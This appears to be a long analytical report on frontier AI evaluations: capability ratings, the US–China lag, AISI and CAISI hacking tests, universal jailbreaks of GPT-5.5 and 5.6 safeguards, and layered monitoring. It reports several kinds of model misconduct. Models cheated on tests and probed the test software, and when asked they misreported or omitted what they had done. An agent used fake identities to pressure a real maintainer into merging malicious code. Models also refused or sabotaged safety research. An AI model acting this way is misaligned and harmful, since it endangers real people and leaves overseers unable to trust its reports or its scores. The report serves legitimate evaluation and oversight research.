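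$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=10^{(R_i-D_j)/400}.$$

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task, its odds are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. A model rated 400 points higher has ten times the odds, 2.5, which is a 71% chance. A model rated 200 points higher has about 3.16 times the odds (the square root of ten), or 0.79, which is a 44% chance.

The same lead is much harder to see on an easy task. If the weaker model already succeeds 90% of the time, a model rated 400 points higher succeeds only about 99% of the time. Saturated benchmarks therefore reveal little about the size of the gap between leading models.

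### From 800 points to eight months

CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.4 mini scored 749. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times higher, so it should succeed 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

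The points have no natural unit. *BRIDGE*, a 2026 paper on predicting how long tasks take people, makes this criticism of item response theory in general, and *BRIDGE* (2026) ties its difficulty scale to human completion times instead. CAISI uses the calendar. It plots the ratings of the best American models against their release dates and fits a straight line, $R(t)=a+bt$. A Chinese model with rating $R$, released at time $t_0$, then lags by

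$$\text{lag}=t_0-\frac{R-a}{b},$$

which is the time since the American line passed the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months before, and CAISI found that the two countries' frontiers were roughly eight months apart in general.

If GPT-5 also rates about 800 points, the American frontier rose 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month. V4 Pro's 28-point margin then equals about half a month of progress at that rate. The choice of benchmarks matters far more, as the individual scores show.

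| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
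| Three mathematics competitions | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The last six of CAISI's nine benchmarks (the mathematics row contains three) seem to support this, since V4 Pro is within five percentage points of Opus 4.6 on all six and ahead on four. Most of the eight-month lag comes from the other three benchmarks, which are the hacking benchmark, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

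CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subjects and to each benchmark within a subject. If that rule applies directly to these nine benchmarks, the three on which V4 Pro did badly would carry half the weight, because hacking and abstract reasoning are subjects with only one benchmark each. The three mathematics competitions together would carry a fifth. CAISI ran only some of the hacking puzzles and used the statistical model to estimate V4 Pro's results on the rest.

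The three low scores deserve to be taken seriously because they come from harder tests with room to separate strong models. CAISI also kept PortBench private and used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen, so V4 Pro is unlikely to have learned the answers in training. Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap for unfamiliar, difficult work, though someone asking science questions would notice a much smaller one.

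The benchmarks can also change between reports. CAISI's list for GLM-5.2, two months after its list for V4 Pro, had no abstract reasoning test. On seven of the eight benchmarks the two models shared, GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro, and on the eighth, a set of hacking puzzles, it scored seven points higher. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to a model six months older, compared with eight months for V4 Pro. Some of that apparent improvement may come from dropping the abstract reasoning test, on which V4 Pro had done badly.

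A month's lag also represents different amounts of ability at different times. By CAISI's figures, the American frontier gained about 200 points in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, then 260 in the roughly two months from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. A developer that stayed two months behind throughout would have fallen much further behind in ability during the second period.

### One ability or several

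The formula assumes that a single ability determines a model's performance on every test. If Opus 4.6 is ahead of V4 Pro at hacking, it should also be ahead at mathematics, apart from chance variation. In CAISI's results, it was slightly behind on all three mathematics tests. A single rating averages over such differences. The assumption can fail even within one subject. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) uses the same formula to represent the hypothesis that a single ability governs all planning tasks, but presents evidence for two abilities.

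Support for a single scale is stronger across ordinary exam questions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Tests of supposedly different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as tests of the same ability did. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) similarly found that most benchmarks used to follow a model's pretraining measured strongly aligned abilities. The alignment was weaker, though still informative, among four tests of finished models.

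Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks, by contrast, often ranked models quite differently even when they had the same stated subject. CAISI was therefore right to report hijacking and refusals separately instead of adding them to its overall rating. But Desai and colleagues left out tasks that need several exchanges with the model, so their results don't show whether exams and long hacking or programming tasks belong on one scale. V4 Pro's scores diverge between these two kinds of test.

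### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July. They ran only a few hacking tests because of how it was hosted, and called the results preliminary.

The main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, then tries to build the most powerful attack it can. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI checked for 16 signs of progress on each vulnerability, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes. It reported the percentage of these signs that a model showed, so a score of 32% doesn't mean that the model completely exploited 32% of the vulnerabilities.

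| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks at the highest level | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The Decoder reported the American ExploitBench average, 49%, from the institutes' chart. The benchmark's highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3's score of zero is solid evidence that it does worse than the American average. If we treat the 41 tasks as a random sample, a model with no successes probably has a true success rate below about 9%.

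Kimi K3 completed the attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts. This gives a much rougher estimate of its success rate, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 40%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it has access, and one genuine success is enough to support that conclusion.

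The size of the gap depends on which American models are in the comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, completed two weeks earlier, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. Kimi K3's 32% is not far below the scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. An American average of 76% must come from stronger models, a more favourable set-up, or both. The set-up may well have changed a little, because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24%.

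UK AISI and CAISI also gave Kimi K3 an overall hacking rating on CAISI's points scale, based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The institutes acknowledged this and gave Kimi K3 a wider uncertainty interval. But ExploitBench only tests attacks on one piece of software, and a model could be relatively better or worse at breaking into websites or moving through a network. The rating wouldn't show this, because the formula treats all these tasks as measures of the same ability.

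Kimi K3 did better in general rankings. In July, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world for overall intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It had dropped to ninth by September as American companies released new models. Kimi K3 ranked high overall in July but scored less than half as high as the leading models at writing exploits, so a general "months behind" figure is a poor guide to a particular danger.

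As in CAISI's earlier tests, the American models ran with their system-level safeguards off, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison therefore measures ability, not how much help each public version would give.

### AISI's four to seven months

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimated the hacking gap without a points scale, by matching each open model to the closed model that performed most like it and counting the months between their releases. On 70 of the institute's narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. These two matches gave the range of four to seven months. Open models released between January and September 2025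 had been six to ten months behind.

CAISI also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6. The two institutes used different tasks and statistics, so their agreement is good evidence that the result is reliable. AISI's matches stayed the same when it used its full set of 96 tasks and raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

AISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro were less consistent. On the narrow tasks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model even when it was new. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has only a few and can't tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks hacking skill or because it does poorly on long tasks of any kind.

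Applied roughly to Kimi K3, AISI's method puts it about five months behind, similar to GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the 16 that AISI had reported for Opus 4.6, which was released five months earlier. The joint assessment, however, described Kimi K3 as significantly below the frontier. Both descriptions are accurate, because American models had improved so quickly in the spring that five months had become a large difference in ability.

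For the same reason, the estimate can't be used to predict when open models will catch up with today's closed ones. UK AISI presents the gap as the time defenders have before that happens, but warns that the matches don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. UK AISI had planned to give Kimi K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 once Kimi K3's weights were public, but its blog listed no such follow-up by late November.

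Price may matter to attackers as much as ability. At advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repeated attempts don't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

Other organisations' estimates are in a similar range. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in September Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind, and that Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. These figures concern different models and tests, so they can't show precisely whether the gap is growing, but they make it unlikely that the lag CAISI found came only from its choice of unusual benchmarks.

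### Choice of tests, elicitation and independence

CAISI could still have chosen tests that exaggerate the lag. It says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. DeepSeek, by contrast, chose which benchmarks to report for its own model. An advance commitment prevents CAISI from choosing benchmarks after seeing the results, but it doesn't determine how much hacking should count compared with mathematics. Outsiders need the task-level results to recalculate the ratings with other weights, and they can't repeat PortBench while it remains private.

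The public benchmarks in the set also have weaknesses. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmark articles by 29 experts, found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests and only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. CAISI's reports compare well on statistics because they include intervals or standard errors for most scores, but these don't make up for poor validity.

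Weak elicitation is a bigger problem for unfamiliar models. Evaluators have spent years learning how to get good results from American models, and a Chinese model may need different prompts or a different scaffold. AISI admits that it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance. A model that uses many tokens for each step may also reach the token limit while it is still making progress.

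CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings their developers recommended, and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check for errors. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower. The scores it reproduced were from question-and-answer tests, but the largest gaps between American and Chinese models were on agent tasks, where CAISI gave the models a standard scaffold. Better elicitation on those tasks might shorten the lag by an unknown amount, though probably only if it helped Chinese models more than American ones.

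CAISI also belongs to a department that promotes the American AI industry. When it published the first DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The test results don't support a claim that broad, and Chinese developers have an obvious reason to distrust its ratings. But CAISI has published findings that favour Chinese companies, including V4 Pro's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Anyone with enough computing power can check much of its work, because the models and most of the benchmarks are public. Just Security argues that Beijing would find it harder to dismiss joint tests with allies as protectionism, and AISI's similar result for GLM-5.2 gives that view some support.

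Political influence can also affect which results are published. According to the first-hand account in the Just Security article, CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. In August 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the department why CAISI had stopped publishing results on political content. Khanna (2026) pointed out that the Action Plan had specifically called for such tests, and none of the three 2026 reports on Chinese models includes them. By November, the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

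## Models that break the rules of a test, and the British incident of July 2026

Any capability score is misleading if the model cheated to get it. On 21 July 2026, AISI published an analysis of cheating in its own hacking tests. A week later, it discovered that agents in another hacking test had been acting against real people on the internet.

### How often models cheat

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut that a model takes to reach its goal by acting outside the task's scope or against its rules. The label doesn't imply an intent to deceive. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. Nobody had prompted the models to do any of this.

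AISI used a language model to examine the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning, and to label both the whole run and the individual actions. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They also checked it against examples of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how often it missed cheating.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts:

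| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 11–18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6–11% |

The intervals assume 475 runs per model, which is the number The Decoder reports for GPT-5.4. All five percentages are consistent with that number, and 95 tasks with five attempts each would produce it. The difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of neighbouring models could easily be due to chance. Repeated attempts at the same task also tend to have the same result, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show.

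AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating. This holds only if false alarms are rare. Suppose a model cheats in a share $c$ of its runs, and the monitor catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the honest ones. The reported rate is then

$$r = s\,c + f\,(1-c).$$

If the monitor catches 80% of cheating and never gives a false alarm, a reported rate of 12.6% means a true rate of about 15.8%. If it also flags 3% of honest runs, the true rate is about 12.5%, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

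Cheating did not consistently increase or decrease with model capability. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, matter a great deal.

Evaluators cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated. When AISI asked, the models did not consistently mention what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but called it permitted, perhaps because it had misunderstood the rules.

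The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating either. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating, because it adjusts how much it writes before each action. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden act in 40% of cases. In other runs, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so this part of the analysis covers only three models.

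### What cheating does to a score

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks. It solves 50 honestly, gets the answer to 12 by cheating, and fails the other 38. Evaluators can treat the 12 cheated runs in three ways:

| Treatment of cheated runs | Score | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 62% | Too high, because the model gets credit for tasks it may be unable to do |
| Count them as failures | 50% | Too low, if the model could have solved some of them honestly |
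| Leave them out | 57% | In either direction, if the cheated tasks were unusually hard or easy |

Unsuccessful cheating can also lower a score, since a model may use up its token budget on a shortcut that doesn't work.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. It said in July that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating had affected its published results. Manual review can establish that a success was genuine if the transcript shows each step from the first weakness to the answer, but it can't rule out cheating that nobody recognised. A person can't read everything in a run that used tens of millions of tokens, so reviewers depend on software to direct them to the suspicious parts. AISI released a tool called Transect to help with this in October 2026. It expects cheating to become harder to find, because more capable models may cheat in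 ways that are harder to detect.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating had already spoiled a June test in which METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The model's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard scaffold. In some runs, it had obtained hidden information about how its answers would be checked.

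METR normally counts cheated runs as failures, and doing so gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

In the example of 100 tasks, treating cheated runs differently moved the score by 12 percentage points. In METR's test, it changed the time horizon by a factor of at least 24. A time horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, and METR had no data for several of these when it left out the cheated runs. The treatment also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that a time horizon of 11.3 hours put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

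METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, relying instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

METR also thinks that a scaffold's prompts and a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. That may be partly why GPT-5.6 Sol set a record for cheating in METR's tests but cheated slightly less than GPT-5.4 in AISI's. A cheating rate measured in one set-up may not hold in another.

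### The incident of 28 July 2026

AISI's analysis described an early warning sign in a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. A model attempting the task ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, and AISI strengthened its systems.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), an agent had tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and had created several fake identities to pressure a human maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July.

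The agents had been attempting AISI's comparison of two cyber ranges. In 10 of the 122 runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The rate of nine runs in 43, about 21%, is not a good estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The runs therefore influenced one another, but success rates and their intervals are normally calculated on the assumption that runs are independent.

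AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said it had never before seen deception and autonomy appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and they did not break out of their isolated machines. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the models differed from the versions customers use.

Several mistakes in the test contributed to the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within its scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. But the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

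### Replaying the attack

AISI later investigated whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. Researchers gave the model a standard summary of its earlier actions, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The edit did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

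The model often agreed that the attack would cause harm and then carried it out. Whenever it misjudged whether a target was real, it mistook a real target for a simulated one. AISI described this as motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue its task.

Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% applies to one point in a transcript that was already leading towards an attack, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would reach that point. The comparison is more informative, because the other models faced similar conditions and usually did not begin the attack.

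The problem is not limited to Mythos 5. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Anthropic has also disclosed four incidents in tests built by another evaluation partner. Anthropic said the partner's set-up told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the real internet.

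### Realism against containment

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of the tests and their environments. The NCSC helped with the changes. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had warned in a statement that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough".

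Other organisations made similar changes. Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* reports that Anthropic now requires outside testers of models with reduced cyber safeguards to use isolated systems, with no internet access by default, and to watch the models throughout. American agencies, including CAISI, published voluntary practices on 16 October. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise testers to allow connections only to approved destinations, through a monitored gateway.

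These restrictions make a test less like a real attack. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. An attacker can also look up technical documents and write to a company's employees. If a model fails on a closed network, evaluators can't tell whether it would have succeeded with internet access. The score is still a lower bound on what the model could do with open access, but it may understate that ability by much more.

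Closing the network also improves validity in one way, because a model can't inflate its score by searching for a published solution. However, restricting access makes the test conditions less realistic.

A list of approved sites is a compromise, but it would not have prevented the July attack on its own if it had included GitHub. The agent acted through GitHub, which programmers also use to download ordinary tools. Evaluators would also have to control what an agent can send or publish there, or give it a private copy of the tools it needs.

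Scores from before and after the change may not be comparable unless AISI retests some older models under the new rules. The institute has continued to test models with their safeguards disabled, including for its December results on the Zero Energy range, according to Help Net Security. The network and the monitoring therefore have to contain the models.

Evaluators can simulate outsiders to study attacks on people without putting anyone at risk, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra. The results depend partly on whether the model treats the simulation as real.

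### When a model looks safer than it is

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make it look safer. Such awareness matters most in propensity tests, which examine unprompted behaviour. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* (2025) describes these tests as still at an early stage.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $q$ of the situations it takes to be real, but recognises a share $a$ of test runs as tests and always behaves well in those. The tests will then show a misbehaviour rate of

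$$q_{\text{test}} = (1-a)\,q.$$

If the true rate is 5% and the model recognises 80% of the tests, evaluators will observe a rate of 1%. More runs would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. To correct it, evaluators would need to know $a$, the share of tests the model recognises, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage AI safety research when placed in the role of coding assistant at an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. A model that refuses cannot secretly sabotage the work, so frequent refusals leave fewer runs in which sabotage could appear.

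In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused such work much less often than earlier models. Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6, and its outputs were more likely to be misleading when compared with its reasoning. Opus 4.7 did not appear to share these problems. AISI cautioned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the tests.

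Tests are hard to make convincing because an agent can look for clues that it is being tested. In another experiment AISI reported in April, an agent inside an isolated test system identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures. Tighter containment might give an agent more clues, since few real company networks are cut off from the internet.

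GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour quite openly, and OpenAI itself noticed and reported incidents. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that the company would also detect more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR also saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol's transcripts.

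This makes a good result hard to interpret. Fewer incidents could mean that a model is better behaved or that it hides more of them. To tell which, evaluators need evidence from outside the test, such as records of the developer's internal use of the model. METR said that a conventional pre-release evaluation can't provide this evidence.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that real people were simulated, and used this to justify attacking them. A model that treats tests as harmless exercises may behave worse in them than in ordinary work, in which case the formula above would get the direction of the error wrong. AISI could not be certain when during the July incident the agent thought it was in a test.

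### How well the tests support claims about loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 19 studies covering eight properties that could contribute to AI systems escaping human control. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on construct validity, external validity and content validity (whether it covers the whole of the property it is about), and settled disagreements by majority vote.

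A study that was insufficient on any of the three counted only as speculative evidence. Studies that mostly deserved caution counted as weak evidence, and only those that were mostly reasonable could support a strong conclusion.

| Conclusion | Properties |
|---|---|
| Weakly plausible | Strategic deception, reward hacking, agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, self-preservation |
| Weakly implausible | Situational awareness |
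| Speculative | Autonomous replication |

(Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a system is scored or rewarded. Goal misgeneralisation means pursuing a goal that fitted the training but is wrong elsewhere.)

None of the 19 studies had high external validity. "Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, yet the evidence was still weak.

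The conclusion about situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was the least stable. Stricter scoring changed it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could change it to "weakly plausible". The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, a year older than the model whose situational awareness METR described as substantial. The review is therefore weak evidence that current models can't recognise a test.

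Uuk and colleagues recommend relying more on observed behaviour than on models' self-reports, which fits AISI's experience with cheating. They also argue that responsible researchers may never achieve high external validity for the most dangerous properties. The July incident illustrates this difficulty. It was more realistic than any of AISI's simulations because its targets were real, but no institute could responsibly repeat it to measure how often a model would do the same.

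## The tested model and the deployed product, with GPT-5.5 as the example

A test result applies directly only to the version of a model that the evaluators received and the settings they used. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The documents it published about that model and its successors show how much a tested version can differ from the ones people use.

### AISI's test of the safeguards

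Before the release, AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration fault.

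AISI's finding therefore concerns safeguards that OpenAI had changed by launch. OpenAI's evidence for the final safeguards comes from other outside testers, and the launch configuration blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that OpenAI had verified from their work. But blocking attacks that testers have already reported is easier than withstanding new ones, and AISI had no chance to try new ones on a correctly configured final version before launch.

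Later evidence suggests that new attacks would have succeeded. AISI tested the next model, GPT-5.6, in several rounds before its launch in July. OpenAI reported that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and that the attacks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix each one before launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

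These times are a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need. During the GPT-5.6 tests, AISI could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and could immediately see how the filters classified each attempt. Real attackers have none of this information, and OpenAI may suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious requests. But attackers can work for months and share what they find.

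### How layers of safeguards combine

GPT-5.5's own refusals are the first layer of protection against misuse for hacking. A fast classifier also sends conversations about cybersecurity to a second model, which blocks any answer it classifies as high-risk.

Suppose the model's refusals fail against a share $a$ of attacks, and the monitor misses a share $b$. If the two layers fail independently, a share $ab$ of attacks gets past both. If the same attacks tend to defeat both layers, the share is higher, up to the smaller of $a$ and $b$:

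$$ab \;\le\; \text{share of attacks that succeed} \;\le\; \min(a,b).$$

With $a = 40\%$ and $b = 20\%$, between 8% and 20% of attacks would succeed. The value for $b$ is realistic, since OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of a set of difficult hacking cases. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make them less likely to fail together.

Serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, which gives the defender many opportunities to block it. If each exchange independently has a 90% chance of getting through, the chance that 50 in a row all get through is about 0.5% ($0.9^{50}$). A universal jailbreak removes this advantage because the same method keeps working, which is why both AISI and OpenAI concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks.

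OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks shows how much results for a model and a whole system can differ. With blocking turned off, the best universal jailbreak from its automated search let GPT-5.6 Sol solve 83.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark called CyberGym, almost the same as its normal score of 83.6%. With blocking on, the success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI made further changes. The zero applies only to that jailbreak, and AISI's experts still found others even though OpenAI's search had used more than 700,000 GPU hours.

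### Seven ways the versions differ

| Difference | Documented example | Does the test overstate or understate risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released one | Understates it if later training adds ability; overstates it if later training adds protection |
| Safeguards | AISI and CAISI each received a version of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals | Overstates what an ordinary user can get, but not what someone who defeats the safeguards can get |
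| System instructions | Developers can change the rules for when GPT-5.5 must ask a user to confirm an action | Understates it if a developer loosens the rules; overstates it if the developer tightens them |
| Tools and memory | Attackers can hide instructions in material that a connected service returns to GPT-5.5 | Understates it if the test gives the model no tools and only one session |
| Token budget | GPT-5.5 Pro puts more computation into each answer | Understates it for products with a larger budget than the test; overstates it for those with a smaller one |
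| Later updates | ChatGPT's default model changed in May, June and August 2026 | Either |
| Other firms' products | Companies build on GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's API, the interface for outside software | Understates it if the product adds tools or sensitive uses; overstates it if the firm adds effective filters |

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, and OpenAI published the system card on 23 April. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model and report any differences. AISI found with Mythos Preview that a newer checkpoint can be much more capable than an older one with the same name.

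AISI's published scores for GPT-5.5 also changed. The system card reported success in 66.7% of attempts at the expert-level hacking tasks and in one of ten attacks on The Last Ones. AISI's own report then gave 71.4% and two of ten, and AISI later raised the second figure to three of ten. The changes are small, and a different checkpoint, extra attempts or corrected scoring could each explain them.

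Evaluators sometimes combine versions of a model. In its hacking tests, CAISI used the launch version of GPT-5.5 and switched to a version with reduced refusals when the launch version refused. The combination performed marginally better than an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. No customer could buy this combination, but it is a reasonable approximation of what someone who can get past refusals could get from the model. SecureBio had the content filters turned off, but the model still refused so often on one agent test that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions about its ability.

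The safeguards also depend on the customer. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra with standard access completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that shows a flaw can be used in an attack. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, a tier for verified defenders. A safeguard test of the standard version would therefore greatly understate what an intruder could do with a defender's stolen account.

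Monitoring also varies by interface. An OpenAI system monitors Astra for signs that it is acting outside a user's instructions. The system does not cover one of the company's two main programming interfaces, and for some requests through the other, it can send an alert but can't pause the conversation.

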